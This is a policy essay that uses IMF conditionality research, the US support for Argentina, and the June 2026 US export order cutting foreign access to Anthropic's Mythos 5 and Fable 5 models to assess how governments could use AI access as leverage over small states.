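In September 2025 Milei's party lost an election in Buenos Aires province, and Argentina's markets came under heavy pressure. National midterm elections were due on 26 October, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised help that he described as a "bridge" to get Milei through them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warren Asks Bessent to Terminate $20 Billion Argentina Swap Line* (2026). In October the Treasury bought pesos directly and agreed a $20 billion currency swap line, under which Argentina's central bank could exchange pesos for dollars and later reverse the trade.

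President Trump met Milei at the White House on 14 October and attached a condition to American support. "If he loses," Trump said, "we are not going to be generous with Argentina." Milei was not on the ballot. Bessent said the next day that American support depended on Argentina's policies and not on the election. No IMF programme contained Trump's condition, and meeting it depended on voters rather than on any law the Argentine government could pass.

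Milei's party won about 41 per cent of the national vote, well ahead of the opposition. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the rescue, attributes the victory largely to the money and the threat. Her explanation is plausible because many Argentines save in dollars and have lived through earlier collapses of the peso. It is hard to prove because the Treasury was supporting the peso in the same weeks, and many voters may have preferred Milei to the opposition anyway.

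Trump's threat was more believable than the IMF's would have been. Argentina's central bank drew only $2.5 billion from the swap line, so the United States could have withdrawn without losing much, while the IMF had more than $50 billion at stake. Bessent announced in January that Argentina had repaid the $2.5 billion in December (Associated Press, *Argentina has repaid its $20 billion credit line from Trump administration*, 2026). He said American taxpayers had made tens of millions of dollars, and the Argentine economist Christian Buteler replied that this profit was interest paid by Argentina's central bank (Buenos Aires Herald, *Argentina repays part of its U.S. currency swap*). In February 2026 Warren complained that the Treasury would neither publish the agreement nor confirm that it had ended, so the rest of the line may still have been available.

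The IMF programme has continued much as before. *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (Morales, 2026) reported that the target for the 2026 budget surplus before interest had fallen from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent of GDP. In July the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, visited Buenos Aires and praised the programme even though Argentina had missed a budget target (MercoPress, *IMF chief says Argentina is in "a strong position"*, 2026). She said the country would need no extra IMF money in 2027, when it elects a president.

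Milei's government has also done things the IMF wanted, such as buying nearly $16 billion for the reserves by late October 2026, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026). IMF staff had agreed to the next payment, but the board had not yet approved it, despite that headline. The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026) put the payment at about $900 million and the expected board vote in early December.

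### Which AI suppliers have this much at stake?

A company that builds a large data centre abroad is exposed to the host country somewhat as the IMF was to Argentina. Once the company has spent billions on the site, cutting off the host means losing the income it expected to recover that money from. The host also controls the land, the electricity and the permits. The American-backed data centres in the Gulf are the obvious candidates for this comparison. It is weaker when the company's home government threatens the cutoff, because the government did not pay for the data centre, although the company can be expected to lobby against a cutoff. The host may also be unable to run the machines without the company's credentials, so both sides would lose from a cutoff.

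A subscription gives a small state no such protection. The provider has not lent money or built anything there, and it can use the same computing power for another customer. If OpenAI closed the accounts of Estonia's schools, they would owe it a month's fees at most, and it would still have its data centres.

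## How often do borrowing governments comply, and who gets easier terms?

Argentina kept receiving money after missing its conditions, but it may not be typical, because few borrowers have owed the IMF so much. Researchers have built databases of hundreds of loan programmes to find out how often governments comply and which ones get lenient treatment. The databases are good evidence on both points, but weaker evidence on whether governments would have done the same without the loans.

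### How many conditions are there?

*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) tests the IMF's claim that it now leaves borrowers more freedom to choose their own policies. Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, said of structural adjustment in 2014, "We do not do that anymore." The researchers recorded every condition they found in the IMF's lending archives, and reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that there were 55,465 in 30 years. They found that the loan documents did not match statements like Lagarde's.

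The IMF's own figures partly support them. Its *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) found that the average number of structural conditions rose by 30 per cent in the programmes of 2012–17, after falling in the years before.

A simple count gives a request for a report the same weight as an order to sell the national airline, so 55,465 is a poor measure of how much the IMF was asking for. IMF staff try to correct for this by grading each condition's depth, meaning how large and lasting a change it requires. They graded most of the conditions in their review as low or medium depth.

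### Two ways to measure compliance

IMF staff examined 133 programmes that were running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) covers 668 programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. The same researchers later published figures for 763 programmes up to 2015 in *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable* (The Conversation). Their results differ greatly from those of the IMF staff.

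| What they measured | Programmes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets that governments met | 133 (2011–17) | About 90% |
| Structural conditions that governments met, on time or late | 133 (2011–17) | 82% |
| Programmes that stalled at least once | 668 (1980–2009) | 56% |
| Programmes that stalled and never resumed | 668 (1980–2009) | 36% |
| Programmes that stalled at least once | 763 (1980–2015) | 67% |
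| Programmes that stalled and never resumed | 763 (1980–2015) | 38% |

The IMF's compliance rates are too high, as its staff acknowledge in a footnote. Staff record whether a government met a condition only when they complete a programme review. If a programme goes so badly that the review never happens, the conditions due then don't enter the database. The share of programmes that went off track midway roughly doubled between the IMF's previous review of conditionality and this one, so the compliance rates may have held up partly because they exclude the worst cases.

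Reinsberg and colleagues count a programme as interrupted if the IMF does not complete a review within 90 days of the planned date, or 180 days for longer loans. This measure includes the failures that the IMF's rates miss, but also programmes that stopped for reasons other than defiance. They cite a study by Mecagni (1999) of 51 interruptions in loans to poor countries. In 33 cases the government had strayed from the agreed policies, in 10 the government had broken down, and in 8 the government and the IMF disagreed about what to do next. A government may also let a programme lapse because its economy has recovered.

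The later figures add 95 programmes but 141 interruptions, so the researchers must have reclassified some of the older programmes. The share that never resumed is a little over a third in both versions.

### Why do governments sign programmes they won't finish?

Reinsberg and colleagues think many programmes fail because they contain too many conditions. They looked at the binding conditions in each programme's first year and controlled for the state of the economy, the type of government and other features of the loan. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions (a typical difference between programmes) raised the likelihood of a permanent interruption by at least 2.4 per cent.

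The researchers trace the excess conditions to how the IMF drafts programmes. The department responsible for the country writes a first version, and other departments can then add conditions on the subjects they care about. Staff prefer to accept the additions because taking a dispute to senior management looks bad. A former head of IMF missions told the researchers that staff's reputations suffer little if the programme later fails.

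Governments sign because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions. The IMF's official historian said nobody had expected Indonesia to meet all 117 conditions of one loan. In 2002, IMF staff reported that waivers were becoming more common for structural conditions but not for macroeconomic ones, and suggested that some programmes had been unrealistic.

Failure can still be expensive for the borrower. In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis used the 763 programmes to show that interruptions were more likely when a programme demanded many market-liberalising reforms, and that governments had to pay more to borrow afterwards. With few other lenders left, they often returned to the IMF. However, the effect of an interruption on borrowing costs is hard to isolate, because investors may be reacting to the problems that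 made the programme fail.

The IMF's board concluded another review of its conditions in September 2026. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* presented the result as an improvement. But the charity Oxfam objected in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026) that the Fund would still ask for large spending cuts at the start of a programme, although many board members shared Oxfam's concerns.

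### Would the government have done it anyway?

Countries go to the IMF when they are in economic trouble. If they then grow more slowly than other countries, the cause may be the loan's conditions or the trouble that led them to borrow. This selection problem also affects studies of compliance. A country in a deep crisis may receive more conditions and be less able to carry them out, in which case the number of conditions didn't cause its failure to comply.

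Compliance rates also overstate a lender's influence when the government had already planned to meet some of the conditions. Suppose a loan has 20 conditions and the government meets 16 of them, a compliance rate of 80 per cent. If it had already planned to do 12 of the 16, the loan changed its policy on only four, which is 20 per cent of all the conditions and half of the eight that the government didn't want. A lender can raise its compliance rate without gaining any influence by asking for things that the borrower already intends to do.

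Researchers can control for reserves, debt and growth, but they can't measure how much a finance minister wants a reform. Reinsberg and colleagues tried to address this with an instrumental variable, which affects the number of conditions but should have no other connection with failure. They compared countries that usually receive many conditions with countries that usually receive few, and measured how the gap in their failure rates changed between years when many countries were borrowing and years when few were. With this method, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more conditions rose from 2.4 to at least 11.5 per cent. The method assumes that years of widespread crisis don't hit the countries that usually receive many conditions harder for some other reason. Reinsberg and colleagues consider such a difference very unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

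The World Bank also lends on conditions. The best-known study of whether such lending can bring about reform, Dollar and Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes* (2000), examined 220 reform programmes. Domestic politics explained which ones succeeded. Programmes succeeded more often under elected governments and in politically stable countries, and less often where the same leader had held power for a long time.

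Some measures of the Bank's own effort, such as staff time, were also correlated with the results. But a lender may send extra staff to a programme because it is already struggling, or prepare more carefully where it expects success. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for this, they found no relationship between any measure of effort and the outcome. They concluded that lenders should look for governments that want to reform instead of trying to create them.

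Their finding is limited because the Bank's own evaluators decided which programmes had succeeded, and because 220 programmes may be too few to detect a small or uneven effect. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office was more positive in a 2021 background paper, which scored the structural conditions in programmes from 2008 to 2019 and found broad support for the idea that they promoted reform and later growth. But a government keen on reform will probably accept stronger conditions and also reform more afterwards, so this result has the same problem of intentions.

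Selection bias will also affect any count of AI agreements. If most of the countries that accept American conditions on chips had already chosen to side with the United States over China, a long list of signatures would be poor evidence of American leverage.

### Leaders who want conditions

A lender has no obvious reason to make a loan depend on a reform that the government wants anyway. *Ownership of IMF Conditionality* (Konstantinidis and Reinsberg, 2024) raises this problem with the IMF's official view that its programmes serve the borrower's own interests. One answer is that the government may lose interest in the reform once it has the money, or lose office. The political scientist James Vreeland gives another in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), arguing that some leaders seek conditions because they face opposition at home.

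Suppose a president wants to cut the budget deficit but expects parliament to refuse. Without a loan, members of parliament can vote against the cuts with few consequences. If the president has signed an IMF agreement that requires the cuts, voting against them means losing the loan and alarming investors, so some members will vote in favour. The president can also tell the public that the IMF insisted on the cuts.

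Vreeland's main example is Uruguay, where President Luis Alberto Lacalle turned to the IMF in 1990 even though the country had plenty of foreign currency. Lacalle wanted economic reforms that had strong opponents in the legislature and the unions. Because a shortage of money can't explain the request, the case is more persuasive than one in which a country needed both the loan and an excuse for reform. Indonesia's economic ministers hoped for similar help against Suharto's family in 1997, though they did need the money soon afterwards.

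In the example of the 20 conditions, the president wanted to cut the deficit but couldn't have got the cut through parliament alone. The agreement did change policy, but calling this a foreign victory over the government would be misleading, because the lender had strengthened one side of a domestic argument. Public statements are poor evidence in such cases. A leader who blames the IMF for a policy they already wanted has reason to exaggerate its pressure, and one who gave in to real pressure may prefer to say the policy was their own.

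### Friends of the large shareholders

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000. He gauged each country's influence with rich governments by the American aid it received, its membership of institutions linking former colonies with former colonial powers, and its votes at the United Nations. When countries with such influence broke their loan conditions, the IMF suspended their programmes for less time.

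They also had more suspensions. This makes sense if a government expects its patrons to get the money restored quickly, because it has less reason to avoid a suspension. Stone concludes that the IMF's threats lacked credibility because donor governments kept intervening, which corresponds to a low p in the p × L condition. His data cover one continent in one decade, and some suspensions may have been short because the problem was easy to fix.

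Temporary membership of the UN Security Council provides a better test, because a country that joins becomes more useful to the United States for a short time while its economy usually stays much the same. Ten of the Council's fifteen members hold their seats for two years and can't be re-elected immediately. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF programme, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

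In another paper, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland counted the conditions in up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Members of the UN Security Council received about 30 per cent fewer. This difference is hard to explain by economic need, but fewer conditions aren't necessarily less demanding. Council membership also isn't entirely random, because countries compete for seats, and a government that is good at winning votes at the UN may also be good at negotiating with the IMF.

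Reinsberg and colleagues found no sign that Council members' programmes were less likely to break down permanently. This does not rule out favourable treatment, because their calculation compares countries with the same number of conditions and the same share of waivers, so it would miss favours given as fewer conditions or more waivers. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a Boston University summary of the research written for the 2026 review, concludes that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders tend to get less stringent conditions.

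A small state can therefore get better terms, at least for a while, by being useful to a powerful government. With AI, that would be the provider's home government. A state that hosts an American base or holds a Council seat might expect Washington to overlook a broken promise about chips, but the provider would not have the same reason to be lenient.

### Elections and organised workers

Governments can also use their weakness at home as an argument for easier terms. Rickard and Caraway's *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* (2014) examined the labour-market conditions attached to IMF loans. The conditions were less stringent in loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election, and stricter the further away the election was. An earlier paper they wrote with Mark Anner, *International negotiations and domestic politics* (2012), covered loans from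 1980 to 2000 and found that democracies with stronger labour movements received less intrusive labour conditions.

Both results suggest that the IMF considers what a government's voters will accept. But governments choose when to negotiate. A prime minister offered harsh terms in March may delay signing until after a June election, which leaves only the milder agreements in the pre-election group. Milder terms on labour may also have come with stricter terms on taxes or spending, which neither study was designed to detect.

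### Which conditions change policy?

The IMF staff's review is the best guide to what governments carry out. Governments complied more often with shallow conditions than with deep ones, and richer countries with better regulators complied more often than others. Compliance with budget targets was high, but governments often didn't meet them in the way they had agreed. They delayed promised cuts to public wages, energy subsidies and pensions, and cut investment instead, because that was quicker and caused less political trouble.

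Reforms that needed many people's cooperation were less successful. Greece and Portugal reversed some of their labour reforms before their programmes ended. Serbia promised to restructure its state companies, but people who benefited from them resisted, and the IMF accepted later dates or a series of smaller steps. General laws on investment or competition were easier to pass and monitor than measures to open up protected trades one by one.

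Compliance also seems to depend on how many institutions must approve a reform, though the evidence for this is thinner. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a 1990s programme in the Philippines in which the IMF would not complete its reviews without changes to both oil prices and taxes. Congress had to approve both, and some IMF staff thought this was more than the political system could manage at once. Earlier researchers had found that programmes were interrupted more often in countries where more people could block a decision, but Reinsberg and colleagues found no clear effect using their own measure of political constraints.

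Lenders are more likely to get a particular measure if they make it a prior action. Prior actions do less to secure the rest of the programme, since a government can pass one law to get the first payment and then stop. IMF staff found that programmes with many prior actions at the start were less likely to be completed, probably because lenders demand them from the governments they trust least.

Small states may also find that the list does not suit them. IMF staff had only a few small-state programmes to examine. In the programmes for the Solomon Islands and Grenada, they found no conditions on preparing for natural disasters, even though either such preparation was an aim of the programme or disasters were one of its main risks.

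Lenders have therefore had most success with quick, visible measures that one ministry controls, such as a tax rate or a cut in investment. They have rarely made lasting changes to how a labour market or state company works unless people inside the country wanted them. A vote at the United Nations is quicker and more visible than any of these measures, and the foreign ministry can usually decide it alone. Dreher and colleagues suspect that the IMF's large shareholders already exchange easier loan terms for influence over the Security Council. If a home government wanted something from a small state in return for access to AI models, a vote would be among the easiest things to ask for and to check.

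## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models, both made by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude series. It did not ask their governments for anything, such as a vote, in return for access. For two months before the cutoff, Anthropic and the White House had been deciding who could use the company's strongest model.

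### Access before June

In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use it as easily as defenders could, so the company did not sell it to the public. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. By early June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

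Anthropic then proposed to extend access to 120 organisations, but the White House blocked the plan. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that officials cited national security and the supply of computing power. At that point nobody had publicly named a partner from outside the United States. Germany's central bank called for European access, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payments operator. The Swiss financial regulator, by contrast, worried that making such models widely available would be dangerous.

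On 5 May a Singaporean minister told parliament, "The Government does not have access to Mythos," and said he knew of no local bank that did. Singapore could not test the model, so it relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts at AI companies, according to its digital ministry, MDDI (2026). The minister added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was easier to get, and that Singapore did not assume it would always have early access to frontier models. Most small states have less to offer an AI company than Singapore does, so they could expect no better access.

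Access widened at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

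Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small state's tax office could never meet that standard, although it would benefit if its software suppliers fixed flaws in their products.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

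Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company switched both models off for everyone.

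The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the specific concern to be that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would obey the directive but disagreed with it. The company called the reported weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same things without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It argued that new releases would practically stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

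Most of what is publicly known about the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the story was told. The directive was not publicly released, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

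### Who lost what

| Who | What they lost | For how long | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users of Fable 5 | Fable 5 | About 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model |
| ENISA | Promised access to Mythos 5 | About three months | OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, at some point before September |
| Other foreign Glasswing partners | Any access they had to Mythos 5 | Beyond 30 June | Probably the older Mythos Preview |
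| Parts of the US National Security Agency | Mythos 5 | Unclear | Possibly earlier versions |

No foreign government is known to have lost a working public service. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for a ministry to build much on it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the order did not affect the ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in Estonia's schools. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the episode was a light test of sensitivity and barely tested vulnerability. If the United States had issued the same order a year after Fable 5's release, or applied it to every American model, the damage could have been far greater.

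ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the clearest case of a foreign public body losing access. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA had begun to use the model. No European banks had access before the cutoff, so none lost it.

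The order also hurt the US government. Some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US government systems, learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of the article's sources thought the agency might still be able to use older versions.

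Private customers had to find out where their software depended on the two models. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could be unknowingly exposed if its systems automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model. Switching to Opus 4.8 might keep a service running, but the company would first have to check its promises to customers and its rules on handling data. A ministry would have to make similar checks.

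### A customer sues

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion makes litigation technology and said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform. It also employed developers in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality.

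Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what US export control law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its complaint, Legion did not blame Anthropic, which it said had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers a model accessed through the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

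The second argument matters to foreign users of every hosted model. If a court accepted it, the government would need new rules or a new law before it could order another cutoff of this kind. But the government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court seems to have ruled on the argument.

### The G7 looks for a way around the order

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". The European Commission said that export controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

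Delegates raised a possible exemption with Lutnick on the margins of the opening dinner. It would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models despite the ban. Diplomats said these partners could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy US AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Clayton and colleagues' model yields a similar prediction about customers who expect coercion.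 Macron's warning carries some weight because France is a large market and has its own AI developer, Mistral.

The summit produced no agreement on access. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to RUSI's commentary, nothing definite came of the meeting beyond remarks on collaboration and regulation, and news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess flaws in AI models. A week later the EU was negotiating with the White House to restore access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Estonia and Greece had the EU to argue for them, while a small state outside such a bloc would have had to approach Washington alone.

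A commentary for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, criticised the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. The order did not cover American cybercriminals, but it shut out French and British specialists protecting power grids. A trusted-partner scheme would have corrected part of this, but only for those Washington agreed to trust.

### How Anthropic got its models back

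On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to foreign partners at the same time, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government on wider access.

Lutnick wrote in his letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in Mythos and Fable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The company had also agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity.

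Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's commitments in more detail. Anthropic would give government testers staff support and earlier access to models that matter for national security, share information about serious weaknesses, and provide computing power for joint research. Before the controls ended, it had trained a new filter to block the behaviour that had worried the government.

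OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving a public order. At the government's request, it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. It also agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, according to Ruwitch in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A foreign ministry that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to protect its access would therefore have found the same government controlling access to OpenAI's latest model.

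### Did the cutoff give Washington leverage over foreign states?

The US government asked Anthropic to change its behaviour but asked nothing of the foreign states whose people lost access, so those states could not have saved their access by changing a law or a vote. They had no notice, and the order gave them no way to appeal. The episode is good evidence that the United States can cut off foreign users within hours, but not that doing so changes a foreign state's policy.

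Conditionality did operate between Washington and Anthropic. The new filter resembled a prior action, since Anthropic built it before the government restored access, and the promises about future models resemble conditions on later loan tranches. But the government's influence is easy to overstate, because Anthropic had been working with US agencies on testing for nearly two years and says its commitments combine existing work with new proposals. Only the additional commitments count as a change, as with a borrower that had already planned some of its reforms.

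The episode should make a later American threat more believable, because the government has shown that it can cut off access and has been willing to do so. But Washington acted over a stated security concern, and it has not shown whether it would cut off a country over a digital tax. Its relations with Anthropic were also unusually bad, as the Department of War had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk and the two were in court. RUSI's commentary describes the order partly as a public demonstration of what the government can do to an AI company.

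The cutoff hurt the United States by taking the models away from American customers and parts of the NSA, and it annoyed allies. Much of the disruption came from separating foreigners from Americans across Anthropic's whole customer base. An order against one small country would probably be much less disruptive, because a provider can block accounts registered or billed there and leave everyone else alone. The June episode is therefore less of a deterrent to cutting off the Maldives than to cutting off Germany.

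Some governments responded by planning to reduce their dependence. In July a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure access if the US imposed further restrictions. MDDI (2026) replied that frontier models were useful for advanced research and cybersecurity but made up a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most other work. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and said Singapore would use several providers. Using several providers would help against another US order only if some of them are outside American control.

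### Control over releases since July

Even though the export controls have ended, the government now has to approve the organisations that receive restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC, an American business broadcaster. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and says the approvals run through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House calls participation voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had also asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for government testing 30 days before general release. After what happened to Anthropic ten days later, a company might reasonably doubt how free it is to decline.

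Foreign public bodies have regained some access, though not always to the newest version. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that Anthropic gave ENISA Mythos 5 in September, by which time ENISA also had OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA did not receive it, according to Techzine.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, although the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch only a week earlier. Anthropic had not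 explained its decision, so it was unclear whether the company or Washington was responsible. A supplier can leave foreign agencies one version behind without anyone issuing an order that those agencies could challenge.

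## What policies have governments demanded in exchange for AI technology?

The United States has asked foreign governments to drop taxes on technology companies, soften online safety rules and restrict their dealings with China. It has relied mainly on tariffs to press for the first two, and has used access to AI chips mostly for the third. The US order of June 2026 came with no demands on the foreign governments whose people lost access.

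### The threat to withhold chips

On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose "substantial additional Tariffs" on any country that kept its digital services taxes or digital regulations, and to restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", according to The Star's *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal*. A digital services tax falls on the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users. Trump wrote that these taxes and regulations were designed to "discriminate against" American technology.

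The US government does not appear to have restricted any country's access to chips on these grounds. Britain kept its tax, and less than four weeks after the threat the United States signed a technology agreement with it. The European Union had said a few days earlier that its digital rules were not up for negotiation, and it did not lose access to chips either.

Trump renewed the threat on 26 June 2026, two weeks after his government had shown that it could cut foreigners off from AI models. This time he promised a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital tax, according to the Associated Press's *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty on countries that impose tax* (2026). The reports mention no export restrictions. A tariff probably suited this purpose better than a chip embargo, because it hurts a country's exporters within weeks. An embargo does its harm slowly,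 costs Nvidia sales and gives buyers a reason to try Chinese hardware.

American pressure had its clearest success before either threat. In the summer of 2025, Canada abandoned a digital tax hours before it was due to take effect, because Trump had suspended trade talks over it. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so its loss from a break, L, was very large even without any mention of AI.

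Trump also said that the 100 per cent tariff would override existing trade deals, "whether implemented, signed, or not", according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). A government that had made concessions for a lower tariff could therefore lose that rate if it introduced a digital services tax. The European Commission replied that it would defend its right to regulate. In July Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies, which he described as "robbing" the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

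### Britain's stalled technology deal

Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, with the United States in September 2025. The two governments would run joint AI research, develop standards together and promote exports of AI models and data centres. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure.

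The deal stalled within months. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, attributes the breakdown to disputes over Britain's limits on American farm products, its online safety rules and its digital services tax. The tax is 2 per cent of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from British users.

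Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, cites a Telegraph report of December 2025 that the United States had pulled out of talks over Britain's plans for AI. Britain intended to apply its Online Safety Act to AI services, so an American objection to the act is also an objection to how Britain governs chatbots. Under the act, the regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or have its site blocked.

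Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, but by late October the two sides had not agreed on the tax or on online safety. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that Britain said in August it was willing to discuss the tax, after the Trump administration had warned that its tariff threat was "not a bluff". Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax only once an international agreement was in place. That has been British policy since the tax began, so its August offer is a smaller concession than it sounds.

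There is also some evidence that governments anticipate American objections. Before becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham suggested that he would enforce technology rules more strongly. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before he took office, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he would not target US technology firms. This shows that diplomats were worried about the American reaction, but not that Burnham dropped a policy because of it.

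Britain risked losing joint research and investment, but not the AI services it already used. The investment was for companies to promise, not the US government. Kirkwood reports that companies, including OpenAI, have since abandoned some of the pledges. If Britain had repealed its tax to secure the £31 billion, it might have lost both the tax revenue and the investment.

### What Malaysia and Cambodia signed

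Malaysia and Cambodia have less bargaining power than Britain and made more written commitments. Both signed trade agreements with Trump in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The terms below come from the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the *Cambodia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

| Article | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
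| 3.1, digital taxes | No digital services tax that discriminates against US companies "in law or in fact" | The same |
| 3.3, digital trade agreements | Consult the United States before signing one that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | The same |
| 3.4, source code | No demanding source code or other technology from US companies as a condition of doing business, with exceptions that include government procurement | The same ban, with an exception only for specific investigations and legal proceedings |
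| 5.2, export controls | Align with all unilateral US export controls in force | Align with relevant US controls case by case, when the United States asks |
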